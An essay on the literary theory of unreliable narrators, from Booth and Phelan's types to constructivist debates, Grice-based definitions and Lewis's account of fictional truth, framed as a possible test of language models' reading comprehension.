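# Unreliable narrators as a test of machine understanding

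## What an unreliable narrator is

An unreliable narrator tells a story that the reader has reason to correct or complete. The narrator may lie, leave out something important, misunderstand what happened, or judge it by standards that the author does not share. Huckleberry Finn, in Mark Twain's novel, believes that he is wicked, but Twain leads the reader to think well of him. The doctor who narrates Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* describes the hunt for a murderer but does not reveal until the end of the book that he is the murderer. The American critic Wayne C. Booth introduced the term in *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961), and literary scholars have argued ever since about exactly what it covers.

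Such stories can also test machines. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to continue a passage by training on very large amounts of text, and its makers usually train it further to answer questions. A program that only repeated the narrator's claims would get a story like Huck's wrong. The test is therefore whether a language model can work out what is true in a story when the narrator is wrong. A further question is whether doing so would show that it grasps the difference between a claim and a fact. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025) takes up one part of this by having models sort first-person texts by type of unreliability.

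### Author, implied author, narrator, character

The author writes the book, and the narrator tells the story inside the fiction. A first-person narrator is also a character in the story, but the narrator and the character can still differ. In Dickens's *Great Expectations*, the grown Pip tells the story of the boy Pip. Booth points out that the older Pip's sympathies are about where the reader's should be, while the younger Pip's drift away and then return.

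Booth placed a third figure, the implied author, between the author and the narrator. The implied author is the author as a reader infers him or her from the book. Booth's main illustration is the eighteenth-century novelist Henry Fielding. Someone who had read only Fielding's satire *Jonathan Wild* would imagine a man absorbed in public affairs and in the damage that ambitious men do once they have power. Someone who had read only *Amelia* would imagine a solemn moralist, with none of the breezy good humour of *Tom Jones*. Each book gives a different picture of Fielding, much as a person's letters to different friends do. Readers build the picture from everything in the book, including which events the author chose to tell and how they turn out, as well as from direct comment. Readers usually can't ask the author whether he or she shares a narrator's opinions, but they can check whether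 the rest of the book supports those opinions.

The events of a story differ from the telling of them. The narrative theorist Brian Richardson illustrates this with the sentences "World War I preceded World War II" and "World War II was preceded by World War I", which mention the wars in different orders but describe the same sequence of events. Theorists call the events the story, or *fabula*, and the telling the discourse, or *sjuzhet*. Unreliability is a fault in the telling. Dan Shen, in the handbook entry *Unreliability*, credits the American theorist Seymour Chatman with the corollary that a narrator's bad character may cause unreliability but is not itself unreliability. A cruel or unbalanced person can still give an accurate account.

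All this assumes that the reader can recover a story behind the telling. Richardson objects that many experimental works have no single recoverable story, and Booth had already listed books, including Samuel Beckett's *Comment c'est*, in which nobody can tell whether the narrator's words are dream, falsehood, fantasy or reality. Calling such narrators "unreliable" is not very useful, because the reader has nothing to correct their accounts against.

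Most of the discussion concerns first-person narrators, but for about two decades after 1961 critics applied the term just as freely to third-person fiction. Then the theorist Marie-Laure Ryan argued that an unreliable third-person narrator is logically impossible. Álvarez-Amorós (2021), in *Revisiting 'Third-Person' Narrative Unreliability*, defends the older practice by separating the one who speaks from the one who perceives. In Henry James's "The Liar", a narrator outside the story relays the thoughts of a painter, Lyon, who badly misjudges a woman's devotion to her husband. The reader has to correct for Lyon's mistake just as they would for a first-person narrator's.

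### Booth's definition and its critics

For Booth, a narrator is reliable if what he says and does agrees with "the norms of the work", meaning the implied author's norms, and unreliable if it does not. He did not think ordinary irony was enough to make a narrator unreliable, even when it was difficult enough to deceive a reader. He also thought of unreliability as a distance that varies in size and kind. The barber who narrates Ring Lardner's "Haircut" is morally distant from Lardner, while Huck's distance from Twain is intellectual. Barry Lyndon is about as far from Thackeray as a narrator can get in every virtue except a certain vitality.

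Booth offered his terms "for lack of better", and critics have found two difficulties in them. One is the word "norms", which suggests values, although many of the narrators whom critics call unreliable get the facts wrong. Álvarez-Amorós takes the definition to cover both, and traces the unclarity to the implied author, whom Booth treats sometimes as a sort of person and sometimes as a property of the text. The other difficulty is how anyone finds out what the norms are. When a first-person narrator is the only voice in the book, as Shen observes, the reader can only infer them, so two readers who infer different implied authors will disagree about the narrator. (Whether the unreliability then belongs to the text or to the reader's hypothesis is the quarrel between the rhetorical and the constructivist approaches.)

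Köppe and Kindt (2011), in *Unreliable Narration With a Narrator and Without*, hold that critics have in practice moved to another standard, accuracy about the facts of the fictional world. Their definition for stories with a narrator is roughly that the narration is unreliable if and only if the work, by its design, authorizes readers to imagine that the narrator's information is not completely accurate. An earlier version also mentioned a failure to give all the relevant information. They dropped that clause because a narrator who omits something vital leaves the reader with a false belief, which already makes the account inaccurate, and because withholding information is not a fault in itself, since a story with an open ending does so without misleading anyone.

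The words "by its design" exclude the author's own mistakes. If a novelist forgets in chapter nine what she wrote in chapter two, the narrator says something false, but the novelist didn't intend the reader to notice. James Phelan, in *Reliable, Unreliable, and Deficient Narration*, calls such accidents "deficient narration" and keeps "unreliable" for what the author intended.

A test of accuracy is clearer than a test of norms, but it may not cover a narrator's bad judgements. A narrator's report of a death can be checked against the facts of the story, but it is much harder to say what the narrator's approval of that death should match. Köppe and Kindt leave open whether their definition covers such judgements, and suggest that a critic might treat them as a separate kind of unreliability, closer to the one Booth had in mind. In their introduction to a journal issue on the subject, Kindt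 and Köppe wrote that after a decade of debate the concept seemed to need clarifying more than ever (*Unreliable Narration*).

### Phelan's six types

Phelan, first with a colleague in 1999 and then in a 2005 book, classified unreliability by what narrators do instead of looking for one standard. Narrators report what happened, interpret it, and evaluate it, sometimes all in one sentence. They can be wrong or fall short at each of these, which makes six types of unreliability.

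In an invented example, a man at a family dinner mocks his brother, who has just lost his job, in front of the guests. The brother leaves the table in tears. Later the man tells the story.

| Role | The narrator is wrong | The narrator falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Misreporting: "He went off laughing." | Underreporting: "He left before the pudding", with no mention of the mockery. |
| Interpreting | Misinterpreting: he mentions the tears and blames the wine. | Underinterpreting: he sees that the joke fell flat and does not see that it humiliated his brother. |
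| Evaluating | Misevaluating: he knows that he humiliated his brother and is proud of his frankness. | Underevaluating: he regrets a small lapse of manners. |

The types overlap. As Shen summarises Phelan, a narrator may misreport because he knows too little or because his values are skewed, and narrators very commonly get the events right but their meaning or worth wrong. The borders are also a matter of degree, since the graver the mockery, the more "a small lapse" looks like a misjudgement rather than an understatement. Phelan came to treat reliability as a continuum. Underreporting is the awkward type for anyone checking a reader's understanding, because the narrator leaves out a fact and the reader has to infer it from the surrounding text.

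### "Oil of Dog"

"Oil of Dog", a story by the American satirist Ambrose Bierce, separates the narrator's three roles about as clearly as any. The bibliography *Ambrose Bierce* dates it to October 1890, and it is one of the few tales Bierce published as *The Parenticide Club*.

Boffer Bings, the narrator, begins by saying his parents were honest. His father boils dogs for an oil that the local doctors prescribe. His mother has a "studio" in the shadow of the village church, where she kills unwanted babies, and the boy carries the bodies to the river. One night he notices a constable watching him and slips into his father's works with a dead baby. Afraid to go out again, he drops it into a cauldron. The oil turns out finer than ever. Boffer explains why, and his parents combine their businesses. Soon they are boiling older children, and then adults. The townspeople meet and pass resolutions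 against them. That night the parents attack each other, he with a noose and she with a dagger, and the dying father drags her into the boiling oil. Boffer moves to another town, where he writes his memoirs, full of remorse for "a heedless act entailing so dismal a commercial disaster".

The reader believes nearly all of these events, because no other voice contradicts them and Boffer freely gives the most damaging details. He strokes the dead baby's hair and mentions the small wound in its breast, "the work of my dear mother". For a few sentences at the start, his euphemisms (his mother "disposed of" babies, and he took away the "debris") might count as underreporting, but their meaning soon becomes clear.

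His interpretations are less reliable. He explains that nature "had thoughtfully provided" the river for getting rid of babies. He notices that every law officer in the district opposes his mother's business but can find no reason for it. He says it wasn't a party question and "it just happened so", which is a clear case of underinterpreting. He correctly works out that the owners of the fattest dogs have forbidden them to play with him, but takes this as a sign that people won't make sacrifices for the sick.

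His evaluations are even worse. He describes his parents as honest and estimable and his mother's influence as holy, and he says constables act from the lowest motives. He uses the word "crime" once, about dropping the body into the oil, after a boyhood spent carrying corpses to the river. He regrets that dropping the body led to the loss of his parents and the ruin of the business.

No character in the story judges the events correctly. The town only passes resolutions censuring the parents, and the chairman of the meeting hints that the town would meet any further raids on the population in "a spirit of hostility", a response hardly saner than Boffer's. Readers apply their own standard and assume that Bierce shares it, because the joke depends on the gap between what Boffer describes and how he feels about it.

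Boffer is clearly unreliable by the 1961 definition. Shen uses him as a counterexample to Chatman, who had reduced unreliability to a conflict between the true events and the narrator's report of them. In "Oil of Dog" the conflict is between what Boffer says and what the author implies. The accuracy test gives a less clear result. Boffer's claim about the river's purpose is false, but his use of "honest" falls in the area that Köppe and Kindt leave open. This matters for testing machines, because a program could retell the plot of "Oil of Dog" without error and still miss that anything is wrong with the narrator.

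### Mistaken narrators and liars

Boffer seems to mean every word. Other narrators set out to deceive, and theorists disagree about how much that difference matters.

Booth thought that unreliability was usually a matter of what Henry James called *inconscience*, in which the narrator is mistaken or claims qualities that the author denies him. Deliberate lying was less usual, though Booth allowed that some modern novelists had relied heavily on it, and named Albert Camus's *The Fall*. He also rejected the idea that readers should trust a narrator simply because the story is told in the first person. Another critic had used that idea to defend the governess who narrates James's ghost story *The Turn of the Screw*, arguing that James could not have made her a pathological liar without breaking the rules of his craft. Booth replied that modern fiction has no such rule, whatever held in James's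 day, and that a reader can be sure only that a narrator who appears to be speaking or writing really is doing so.

Greta Olson, writing in 2003, classified unreliable narrators by the cause of their unreliability. Her fallible narrators go wrong because of their circumstances, and her untrustworthy narrators because of their disposition. She expected readers to make allowances for a fallible narrator and to be suspicious of an untrustworthy one. Two of Chatman's examples fit her scheme well. Marlow in Conrad's *Lord Jim* is fallible because he lacks information, and Jason Compson in Faulkner's *The Sound and the Fury* is untrustworthy because he is greedy. Boffer is harder to classify because he got his values from growing up in the trade, and by the time he writes his memoirs they are part of his disposition. Shen finds the distinction valuable but the labels unfortunate, since Booth had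 used "fallible", "untrustworthy" and "unreliable" interchangeably, and proposes "circumstantially" and "dispositionally" unreliable instead.

The critic Daniel Schwarz went further and reserved the word for untruthful narrators. He called Stevens, the self-deceiving butler who narrates Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, "more an imperceptive than unreliable narrator". Shen answers that even an honest narrator is unreliable if their words report, interpret or evaluate incorrectly or insufficiently. Monika Fludernik's work supports that answer, because the same factual error can come from a deliberate lie, a lack of information or mental illness. If lying were the criterion, readers would have to identify the cause of an error before they could call the narrator unreliable, but in practice they often notice that the account is wrong and then wonder why. Köppe and Kindt likewise put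 the "narrating idiot" and the "artful deceiver" under a single definition.

The broad usage is better, and it includes liars, concealers and the honestly mistaken. These narrators give the reader different amounts of evidence. Boffer reveals the evidence against his family because he doesn't realize it is evidence. A narrator who knows that someone is listening, and has something to hide, can leave such evidence out. Tamar Yacobi, a theorist who otherwise stresses the reader's role in deciding who is unreliable, judged the unreliability of such self-conscious narrators harder to detect.

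## Theories of how readers detect unreliability

Readers usually judge a narrator unreliable in four steps, often too quickly to notice. They start by believing the narrator, come across something that doesn't fit, blame the narrator for it, and work out another version of events. Theorists disagree most about the third step, because a detail that doesn't fit can have other causes.

### Trust by default

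The German theorist Ansgar Nünning notes in *Reconceptualizing the Theory and Generic Scope of Unreliable Narration* that most critics treat reliability as the normal case. William Riggan, who wrote a 1981 book on unreliable first-person narrators, thought that readers naturally give a narrator as much credit as human memory and ability allow. Kathleen Wall, in a 1994 article on *The Remains of the Day*, described the imaginary speaker this habit assumes, a rational person who knows his own mind and whose language gives a clear view of the real world. She doubted that any narrator fully fits this description and held that all narrators, like all people, are unreliable to some degree.

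Readers have good reason to believe narrators by default, since otherwise they would have no story. In history or in court, as Yacobi points out in *Narrative and Normative Pattern*, people who doubt a report can look for documents and other witnesses, but the reader of *Moby-Dick* has only Ishmael. Readers also cannot always rely on what is possible in real life. If a historian reports that a man rose into the air, we conclude that the historian is wrong, but in a novel the man may really have risen. A reader who comes to doubt a narrator therefore has to build the doubt from material that the same narrator supplied. Yacobi grants that this looks like a vicious circle. She thinks readers escape it by asking whether the narrator's outlook fits the purposes of the work as a whole, instead of measuring the account against an independent reality.

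Readers often trust a narrator about some things but not others. Suppose a man writes about the winter he spent looking after his rich aunt. "The house was always warm," he says, and a page later he remarks that he had to break the ice in the washbasin before he could shave. Most readers will believe the detail about the ice and stop believing that the house was warm. He had no reason to invent the ice, but a warm house makes him look good. Wall thought that readers use what they know of human psychology and history this way to judge how accurate a statement is likely to be and why someone would make it, and that the habit is so ingrained that they probably don't notice it.

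### Signals

Critics often use metaphors to explain how the doubt arises. Chatman wrote of reading "between the lines", and others say that something goes on behind the narrator's back. Nünning complains that neither phrase explains how anyone recognises an unreliable narrator. His own explanation is dramatic irony, the theatre term for an audience knowing more than the character who is speaking. The reader takes each sentence both as what the narrator wants to say and as evidence about the narrator. The nephew mentions the ice to show how much he put up with, and the reader learns from it that an old woman spent the winter in a freezing house.

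His story can supply an example of each of the usual signals.

| Signal | In the nephew's story |
|---|---|
| The narrator's view clashes with the facts | "The house was always warm", although ice forms in the washbasin. |
| The outcome contradicts an earlier report | In November he calls her illness a slight chill. In December he complains about the price of the coffin. |
| Other characters consistently disagree | The cook, the vicar and the postman all ask why the old lady never comes to the window. He puts it down to village nosiness. |
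| The narrator's own words conflict | "I never touched her money, and I have paid nearly all of it back." |
| An image cuts both ways | "I watched over her like a cat at a mousehole." |
| Conduct contradicts professed principles | He says that old people need company, and he turns her visitors away. |
| A verbal habit betrays a preoccupation | He can't mention her will without adding "not that I ever gave it a thought". |

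Most of the signals on the list come from the narrative theorist Shlomith Rimmon-Kenan, who in 1983 named clashes with facts, outcomes and other characters, as well as contradictions and double-edged images in the narrator's own language. Riggan contributed the gap between a narrator's conduct and principles. Wall contributed verbal habits, which she thought might be among the most readily available signals. In *Unreliability*, Shen objects that this is true of some texts but not necessarily of others. The theorist Per Krogh Hansen classified unreliable narration by where the evidence for it lies.

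None of these signals is conclusive, because a reader who finds a discrepancy still has to decide what caused it. Nervous people with nothing to hide also have verbal habits. The cook, the vicar and the postman may be wrong, and their words reach the reader only through the nephew, who could have invented them. If the aunt's illness did look like a chill in November, the nephew made an honest mistake that her doctor might have made too.

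Some signs of unreliability are explicit. Gogol put the word "madman" in the title of a story, and the narrator of Justine Larbalestier's novel *Liar* admits to being a liar and promises to reform. In Faulkner's "Barn Burning", a boy consoles himself by thinking his father was brave in the war, and the narrator adds in the same sentence that the father went there to loot, which the boy doesn't know. Sternberg and Yacobi (2023) show in *A (in)confiabilidade no discurso narrativo*, a long survey first published in English in 2015, that readers have to weigh even open accusations. The Spanish narrator of *Don Quixote* warns that his source, a Moorish historian, belongs to a nation of liars. He then concedes that a Moor would sooner understate a Christian knight's merits than exaggerate them, so the historian's praise is probably true. Cervantes may be mocking the Moor, the Spaniard, or both.

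### Five ways to explain an oddity

Yacobi's starting point, in an article of 1981, was what readers do with anything in a text that fails to make sense. She described five "mechanisms" for making sense of it, and blaming the narrator is only one of them. Take this invented passage:

> My brother drowned on the Tuesday and we buried him on the Friday, in the rain. On the Saturday he came down late to breakfast, and Mother scolded him about his boots.

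A reader may explain the breakfast by how the text was produced, which Yacobi calls the genetic explanation. The author may have merged two brothers into one in revision and overlooked a paragraph, or the printer may have mixed up the pages. Early editions of Thackeray's *Vanity Fair*, for example, described Jos Sedley's visit to his family before his decision to postpone it, and the printer of James's *The Ambassadors* put two chapters in the wrong order. A reader who accepts this explanation corrects the text and draws no conclusion about the narrator.

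The passage's genre may also allow such contradictions. In a farce, a character who dies in one scene may turn up in the next, and readers accept it. Genre can excuse even quite serious contradictions. Gulliver is appalled by war in Lilliput and later recommends terrible weapons on England's behalf. The critic Sheldon Sacks argued that a satire needs no consistent hero because its real target lies outside the book, so Gulliver's inconsistency is weak evidence about his reliability.

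On the existential explanation, the brother did come back for breakfast, because the drowned can return in the world of this story. The mother's concern about the boots suggests that the family is used to it. Readers of Kafka's *The Metamorphosis* similarly accept that a man has turned into vermin overnight. This explanation differs from an explanation by genre because the rules of the world may belong to a single work. In Muriel Spark's "The Seraph and the Zambesi", a six-winged seraph appears among ordinary people and two characters borrowed from Baudelaire, and Sternberg and Yacobi know of no established type of story that would lead a reader to expect this combination.

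The functional explanation appeals to the author's purpose. The author may set the funeral and the breakfast side by side to make readers feel how unreal a death seems in its first week, or to make them curious enough to keep reading.

The last explanation is perspectival and attributes the oddity to the narrator. A grieving sister may be seeing a brother who isn't there, a small child may have misunderstood whose funeral it was, or an accomplice in an insurance fraud may have forgotten for a moment that the brother is supposed to be dead. All three narrators are unreliable, but the brother is dead only in the sister's case, so the reader still has to work out what happened. The next page might help if other drowned men appear at the market, the mother lays a place at which nobody sits, or a man from the insurance company calls.

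Sternberg and Yacobi hold that the functional explanation can combine with any of the others except the genetic one, since an author's slip serves no purpose. For example, Twain makes Huck naive to direct the irony at the society that taught him to think himself wicked. The existential and perspectival explanations usually compete, because the first attributes the strangeness to the world of the story and the second to the report of it. Stories about the Nazi death camps can leave a reader unsure which applies, since the real events go so far beyond anything the reader has experienced.

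Readers tend to call something the author's mistake only as a last resort, and this reluctance can lead them to overly clever explanations. In the Hebrew text of the First Book of Samuel, Saul is one year old when he begins to reign, although he is also the tallest man in Israel. The ancient rabbis, who believed scripture contained no errors, explained that he was as innocent as a one-year-old. Similarly, some critics have concluded that Humbert Humbert, the narrator of Nabokov's *Lolita*, invented or imagined killing his rival, Quilty, because the dates he gives don't add up. If the dates are Nabokov's own slip, as Brian Boyd has argued, those critics based their interpretation on an arithmetic mistake.

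### Choosing between explanations

Yacobi thinks that the better explanation is the one that makes sense of more of the text with fewer implausible assumptions. She compares two works in which someone calmly recommends something outrageous. The barber in Lardner's "Haircut" describes cruel tricks as great fun, and he goes so far that the reader must wonder whether he is being ironic. He is sincere, because his character, style and opinions remain consistent to the end. In "Draft of a Reparations Agreement", by the Hebrew poet Dan Pagis, a speaker with the manner of an official promises the victims of the Holocaust that everything will be returned, "the scream back into the throat", the gold teeth to the jaw. At first he seems as sincere as the barber, and too obtuse to see that money cannot repair murder. But anyone who meant these lines literally would also have to believe that time can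 run backwards, and by the end, when it becomes clear that he is addressing the dead, the literal reading is untenable. The speaker is a reliable ironist who shares the poet's view that no reparation is possible.

In both cases readers agree about the values involved and only have to decide where the speaker stands. The task is harder when the author's own values are unusual. Pozdnishev, in Tolstoy's "The Kreutzer Sonata", has killed his wife and argues that human beings should give up sex. Tolstoy chose an epigraph in which Jesus speaks against marriage, defended similar views in an afterword, and had the listener within the story gradually come round to Pozdnishev's ideas. Yacobi concludes that Pozdnishev is in essence Tolstoy's spokesman. A reader who relied on common sense alone would take him for a madman making excuses and wrongly judge him unreliable.

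*Wuthering Heights* poses the opposite difficulty. Its main narrator, the housekeeper Nelly Dean, is sensible and conventional, but most modern critics think Emily Brontë sympathized with the wild lovers Nelly disapproves of. Mark Schorer argued in 1949 that Brontë set out to vindicate the lovers but that writing the novel changed her mind. In his view, the finished book supports Nelly, and the passages that seem to undermine her are left over from the abandoned plan. John Mathison argued in 1956 that readers must keep rejecting Nelly's view. Yacobi doesn't say whether the passages that seem to undermine Nelly should be explained by her unreliability, as Mathison thought, or by the novel's composition, as Schorer did.

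### What readers bring with them

The constructivist approach, which Yacobi pioneered, treats unreliability as a hypothesis the reader forms. Yacobi still has the reader imagine an author behind the narrator. Nünning, in the 1990s, wanted to do without that figure. He argued that critics who claim to measure a narrator against the implied author really measure him against their own standards. Riggan, for instance, wrote that a narrator's philosophy may reveal his unreliability by offending "normal moral standards" or "basic common sense and human decency". Nünning says that these are Riggan's own standards and that no generally accepted standard of normality exists.

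He proposed studying the standards directly as "frames", the background knowledge people use to interpret what they encounter. Some frames come from everyday life, including general knowledge of the world, ideas about how personality works, a sense of the norms of the author's period, and the reader's own values. Others come from reading, such as genre conventions and stock characters like the roguish picaro. Readers make sense of an oddity by relating it to one of these frames, a process the critic Jonathan Culler called naturalization.

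The example of the nephew and his aunt shows how much a reader's frames can affect their judgment of the narrator. A reader who knows that ice in the washbasin was ordinary in an unheated Victorian bedroom will not take it as a sign that the nephew is unreliable. A reader of crime novels will suspect him from the words "rich aunt", before he has said anything odd. Nünning adds that a narrator who seems unreliable by psychological standards may be reliable if the book is science fiction.

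He then concluded, in deliberately shocking terms, that "a pederast would not find anything wrong with *Lolita*" and that a man who makes love to dummies would see little wrong with the narrator of Ian McEwan's "Dead As They Come". Someone used to watching his beloved mother dispose of unwelcome babies, as Boffer Bings is, would find nothing objectionable in Bierce's *The Parenticide Club*.

Nünning's remark is hard to deny as a claim about which readers notice a narrator's faulty moral judgements. It applies much less to errors of fact, since a reader of any morals can notice that Humbert's dates don't add up. It also doesn't follow that Humbert *is* reliable when a paedophile reads him. Sternberg and Yacobi point out that Nünning never settles who or what decides whether a narrator is unreliable. Just before the remark he derives unreliability from the reader's mind and the text together,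 in the remark he relies on the reader's mind alone, and elsewhere he appeals to the norms of the whole text. They add that if the paedophile is a legitimate judge, Nünning has no grounds for objecting to critics who judge by common sense. An ardent atheist would be equally entitled to call the narrator of *Paradise Lost* unreliable. Nünning's own list of literary frames ends with the structure and norms of the work itself, which is very nearly the standard Booth proposed in 1961.

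By 2005 Nünning had accepted the implied author and was looking for a compromise that he called a cognitive-rhetorical approach. He criticised constructivists for neglecting the author's part and Booth's followers for paying too little attention to readers' assumptions. He wanted to ask which signals lead a reader to doubt a narrator, and how an implied author supplies them. He repeated the remark about *Lolita* in the same essay. Sternberg and Yacobi think that his change of mind made his position no more coherent.

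### The author as the standard

Shen defends the rhetorical approach, in which authors build unreliability into the text for readers to find. She acknowledges in *Unreliability* that this approach covers only the gap between narrator and implied author, while the constructivist approach covers how actual readers interpret oddities in general. The two conflict over what counts as a correct reading. A strict constructivist considers it equally valid to attribute a narrator's dubious claim to the author's carelessness or to the narrator's unreliability. Shen considers blaming carelessness a misreading if the author planted the claim as a signal.

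She also argues that constructivists can't keep to their own principle. When Yacobi calls the unreliability of self-conscious narrators harder to detect, she implies that it is in the text before anyone finds it. Nünning's questions about how an implied author supplies clues also belong to the rhetorical approach. In *Consolidation out of Diversification in Narratology*, Shen (2013) extends the argument to critics of this school in general, who tend to call all readings equally valid when they describe other people's, but go back to asking what the author meant when they interpret a book themselves. She concludes that the approaches complement each other and don't really conflict, which is milder than her verdict in the handbook.

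Shen also uses *Lolita* as her example. Bruno Zerweck observed in 2001 that a reader who applies real-world frames will find the novel a highly unreliable narrative, while a reader who applies literary frames may find it a subtle game with the convention of unreliability. A constructivist can simply describe both readings, but Shen says that a rhetorical critic should choose the stronger hypothesis as the one Nabokov intended. Zerweck later gave the history of such frames even more weight in *The 'Death' of the Unreliable Narrator*, and questioned whether the concept has much relevance to contemporary fiction. Shen doesn't object to that kind of history as long as the author remains the standard, and she cites with approval Vera Nünning's study of how readers' changing assumptions distorted the meaning of *The Vicar of Wakefield*.

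Shen is right that the word "misreading" needs a standard outside the individual reader, and any test that marks answers as right or wrong depends on one. But her standard is not fully independent of readers, because they have to infer the author's norms, and readers who agree to be guided by Brontë can still disagree about what Brontë thought. The rhetorical approach clarifies what Mathison and Schorer disagree about, but it can't settle their disagreement.

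### Breaking the rules of conversation

The linguist Theresa Heyd came to the problem from outside literary theory. In 2006 she proposed a definition that uses the British philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Grice held that people who talk to each other assume that they are cooperating, and that each will say what the purpose of the talk requires. He called this the cooperative principle and divided it into four groups of maxims:

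- Quantity: give as much information as the listener needs, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Speakers often break a maxim openly to convey something without saying it. Suppose a woman asks a friend whether the new restaurant is any good, and he replies that the chairs are comfortable. He has plainly told her less than she wanted to know, so she gathers that the food is bad. Grice called a meaning conveyed in this way an implicature. If the food had made the friend ill and he had told her it was lovely, he would have broken a maxim quietly and misled her.

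Heyd therefore calls narrators unreliable when they break the cooperative principle and don't mean the breach to carry an implicature. She tested the definition on *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, *The Remains of the Day* and Edgar Allan Poe's "The Tell-Tale Heart", and found that unreliable narrators differ in how far they intend the violation. Christie's doctor knows what he is leaving out, whereas Poe's murderer offers his careful planning as proof of his sanity and doesn't seem to realise that it makes him look insane.

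In a 2011 article, also called *Unreliability*, Heyd traced the effect to the maxims of quality and quantity in particular, which correspond closely to misreporting and underreporting. When the man at the family dinner says that his brother "went off laughing", he breaks the maxim of quality, and when he says only that his brother left before the pudding, he breaks the maxim of quantity. Heyd also explained that a deceptive narrator doesn't make the novelist a liar, because the novelist displays the words that the narrator asserts. She concluded that verbal signals are neither necessary nor sufficient for unreliability. They often cluster in books with unreliable narrators because the narrators use the strategies of polite speech and the writing imitates talk between people who are close.

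The clause about implicature handles irony well. Pagis's official breaks the maxim of quality in every line, but openly and expecting to be understood, so Heyd's definition counts him as reliable, as Yacobi's reading does. The definition fits honest narrators less well. Heyd wrote in 2011 that an unreliable narrative has a deceptive stance at its core, but Boffer Bings means every word and hides nothing. He arguably breaks a maxim by claiming without adequate evidence that the river exists for the disposal of babies, but it is much harder to find a maxim that he breaks by calling his mother's influence holy.

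## What is true in a story whose narrator is wrong

Every account of unreliability so far assumes that there is something for the narrator to get wrong. Readers of the nephew's story have only his sentences to go on, yet they rightly conclude that his aunt's house was cold. Something besides his sentences must therefore determine what the house was like. Philosophers use "fictional truth" for what is the case in a story, whether or not the narrator says so, and they have disagreed since the 1970s about what determines it.

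### The narrator's word

One answer is that whatever a fictional text states is true in its story. Maier and Semeijn, in *Extracting fictional truth from unreliable sources*, call this principle Authorial Authority and admit that it is a natural one. When Tolkien wrote that Frodo had a trying afternoon, Frodo had one, whereas a historian who gives the wrong height for Napoleon doesn't change his height. But suppose a farmhand explains himself to his employer:

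> I locked the henhouse at nine on Tuesday, as I do every night. In the morning the door stood open and there were feathers all down the lane. I would have locked it again, but the key was in the coat I left at my sister's on Sunday. Foxes are learning to pick locks.

Nearly every reader will conclude that the narrator left the door unlocked and a fox walked in, though no sentence in the passage states this. If everything he states is true, then foxes in this story pick locks, and on Tuesday he turned a key that had been at his sister's since Sunday.

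So the principle counts the farmhand's excuse as true in the story and leaves out the unlocked door. It also leaves out many truths when the narrator is honest. *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision* (Badura and Berto, 2018) gives the example of Heathcliff's last meeting with Catherine in *Wuthering Heights*. Brontë doesn't describe his clothes in that scene, but in the story he is dressed as an eighteenth-century country gentleman and not as a circus clown.

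### Telling a story as known fact

In *Truth in fiction*, the philosopher David Lewis (1978) started from the idea that storytellers pretend to tell the truth about things they know, and asked what would have been the case if the pretence had been real. He posed the question in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. In some possible worlds, a real Dr Watson publishes the Sherlock Holmes stories, word for word, as a truthful memoir.

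Lewis's preliminary version counts a statement as true in a story only if it holds in every world where somebody tells that story as known fact. This is too strict. Holmes lives in Baker Street, so it should be true in the stories that he lives nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo. But Conan Doyle never says so, and London has a different layout in some of the worlds where Watson's memoir is true. Lewis therefore gave more weight to worlds that resemble a chosen background, and offered two choices of background.

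Let F be the set of worlds where somebody tells the story f as known fact. Let P(w) mean that the statement P is true at world w, let a be the actual world, and let w <ₓ v mean that w differs less from world x than v does. Analysis 1 then runs:

> In f, P ⇔ ∃w ∈ F ( P(w) ∧ ∀v ∈ F ( ¬P(v) → w <ₐ v ) )

A claim P is true in a story if P would have been true had somebody told the story as known fact. More precisely, P is true in the story if some world where somebody tells the story as known fact, and P holds, is more like ours than any world where somebody tells it as known fact and P fails. The position of Baker Street in the Sherlock Holmes stories therefore comes from real London.

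Analysis 2 replaces the actual world with the open beliefs of the author's community. A belief is open if more or less everyone in the community holds it, believes that the others hold it, and so on. Let B be the set of worlds at which all of these beliefs are true.

> In f, P ⇔ ∀x ∈ B ∃w ∈ F ( P(w) ∧ ∀v ∈ F ( ¬P(v) → w <ₓ v ) )

In words, the comparison must favour P from the standpoint of every world that fits the community's beliefs.

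Whether a character is right can depend on which analysis we use. In "The Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a Russell's viper killed a woman and escaped up a bell rope. Real Russell's vipers can't climb ropes, and Conan Doyle never confirms the solution, so Holmes got the case wrong on Analysis 1, which relies on real-world facts. On Analysis 2, which relies on what people believed where the story was first told, he solved it if Conan Doyle's first readers thought such snakes could climb. Researchers have since turned these analyses into questions for language models.

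The philosopher Gregory Currie (1986), in *Fictional Truth*, raised the same objection using Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw*, whose critics dispute whether the governess sees ghosts or imagines them. The actual world contains plenty of disturbed people and, Currie assumes, no ghosts, so on Analysis 1 the governess is mad. But someone who doesn't believe in ghosts can still read the book as a ghost story, and Currie thinks a reader's opinion about real ghosts shouldn't settle whether the governess sees them. Analysis 2 avoids this result because Victorian opinion was reasonably tolerant of ghosts.

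Badura and Berto illustrate a separate problem with Analysis 2 using an imaginary novel. Kurt, who lives in Nazi Germany and opposes the Nazis, writes about a Jewish hero, Shlomi, and a Nazi villain, Becker. If the beliefs of Kurt's society supply the background, it is true in the novel that Shlomi is a lesser human being. If Becker were the narrator, Analysis 2 would count him as reliable on this point, which Kurt wrote the book to reject.

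### Narrators who lie

Neither analysis, as it stands, gives the right result for the farmhand. Nobody can know something false, so in every world where he tells his story as known fact, foxes are learning to pick locks. Lewis dealt with such cases in a footnote. When a storyteller isn't pretending to report known facts, he wrote, we should consider the worlds where "the act of storytelling really is whatever it purports to be", for example ravings. The farmhand's speech purports to be a poor excuse. In the worlds most like ours where a farmhand really makes that excuse, foxes are ordinary and he forgot the door.

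The amendment works only for a reader who has already recognised the speech as an excuse. Recognising it requires the kind of signals that Rimmon-Kenan and Wall listed, and Lewis's theory applies only after the reader has done so.

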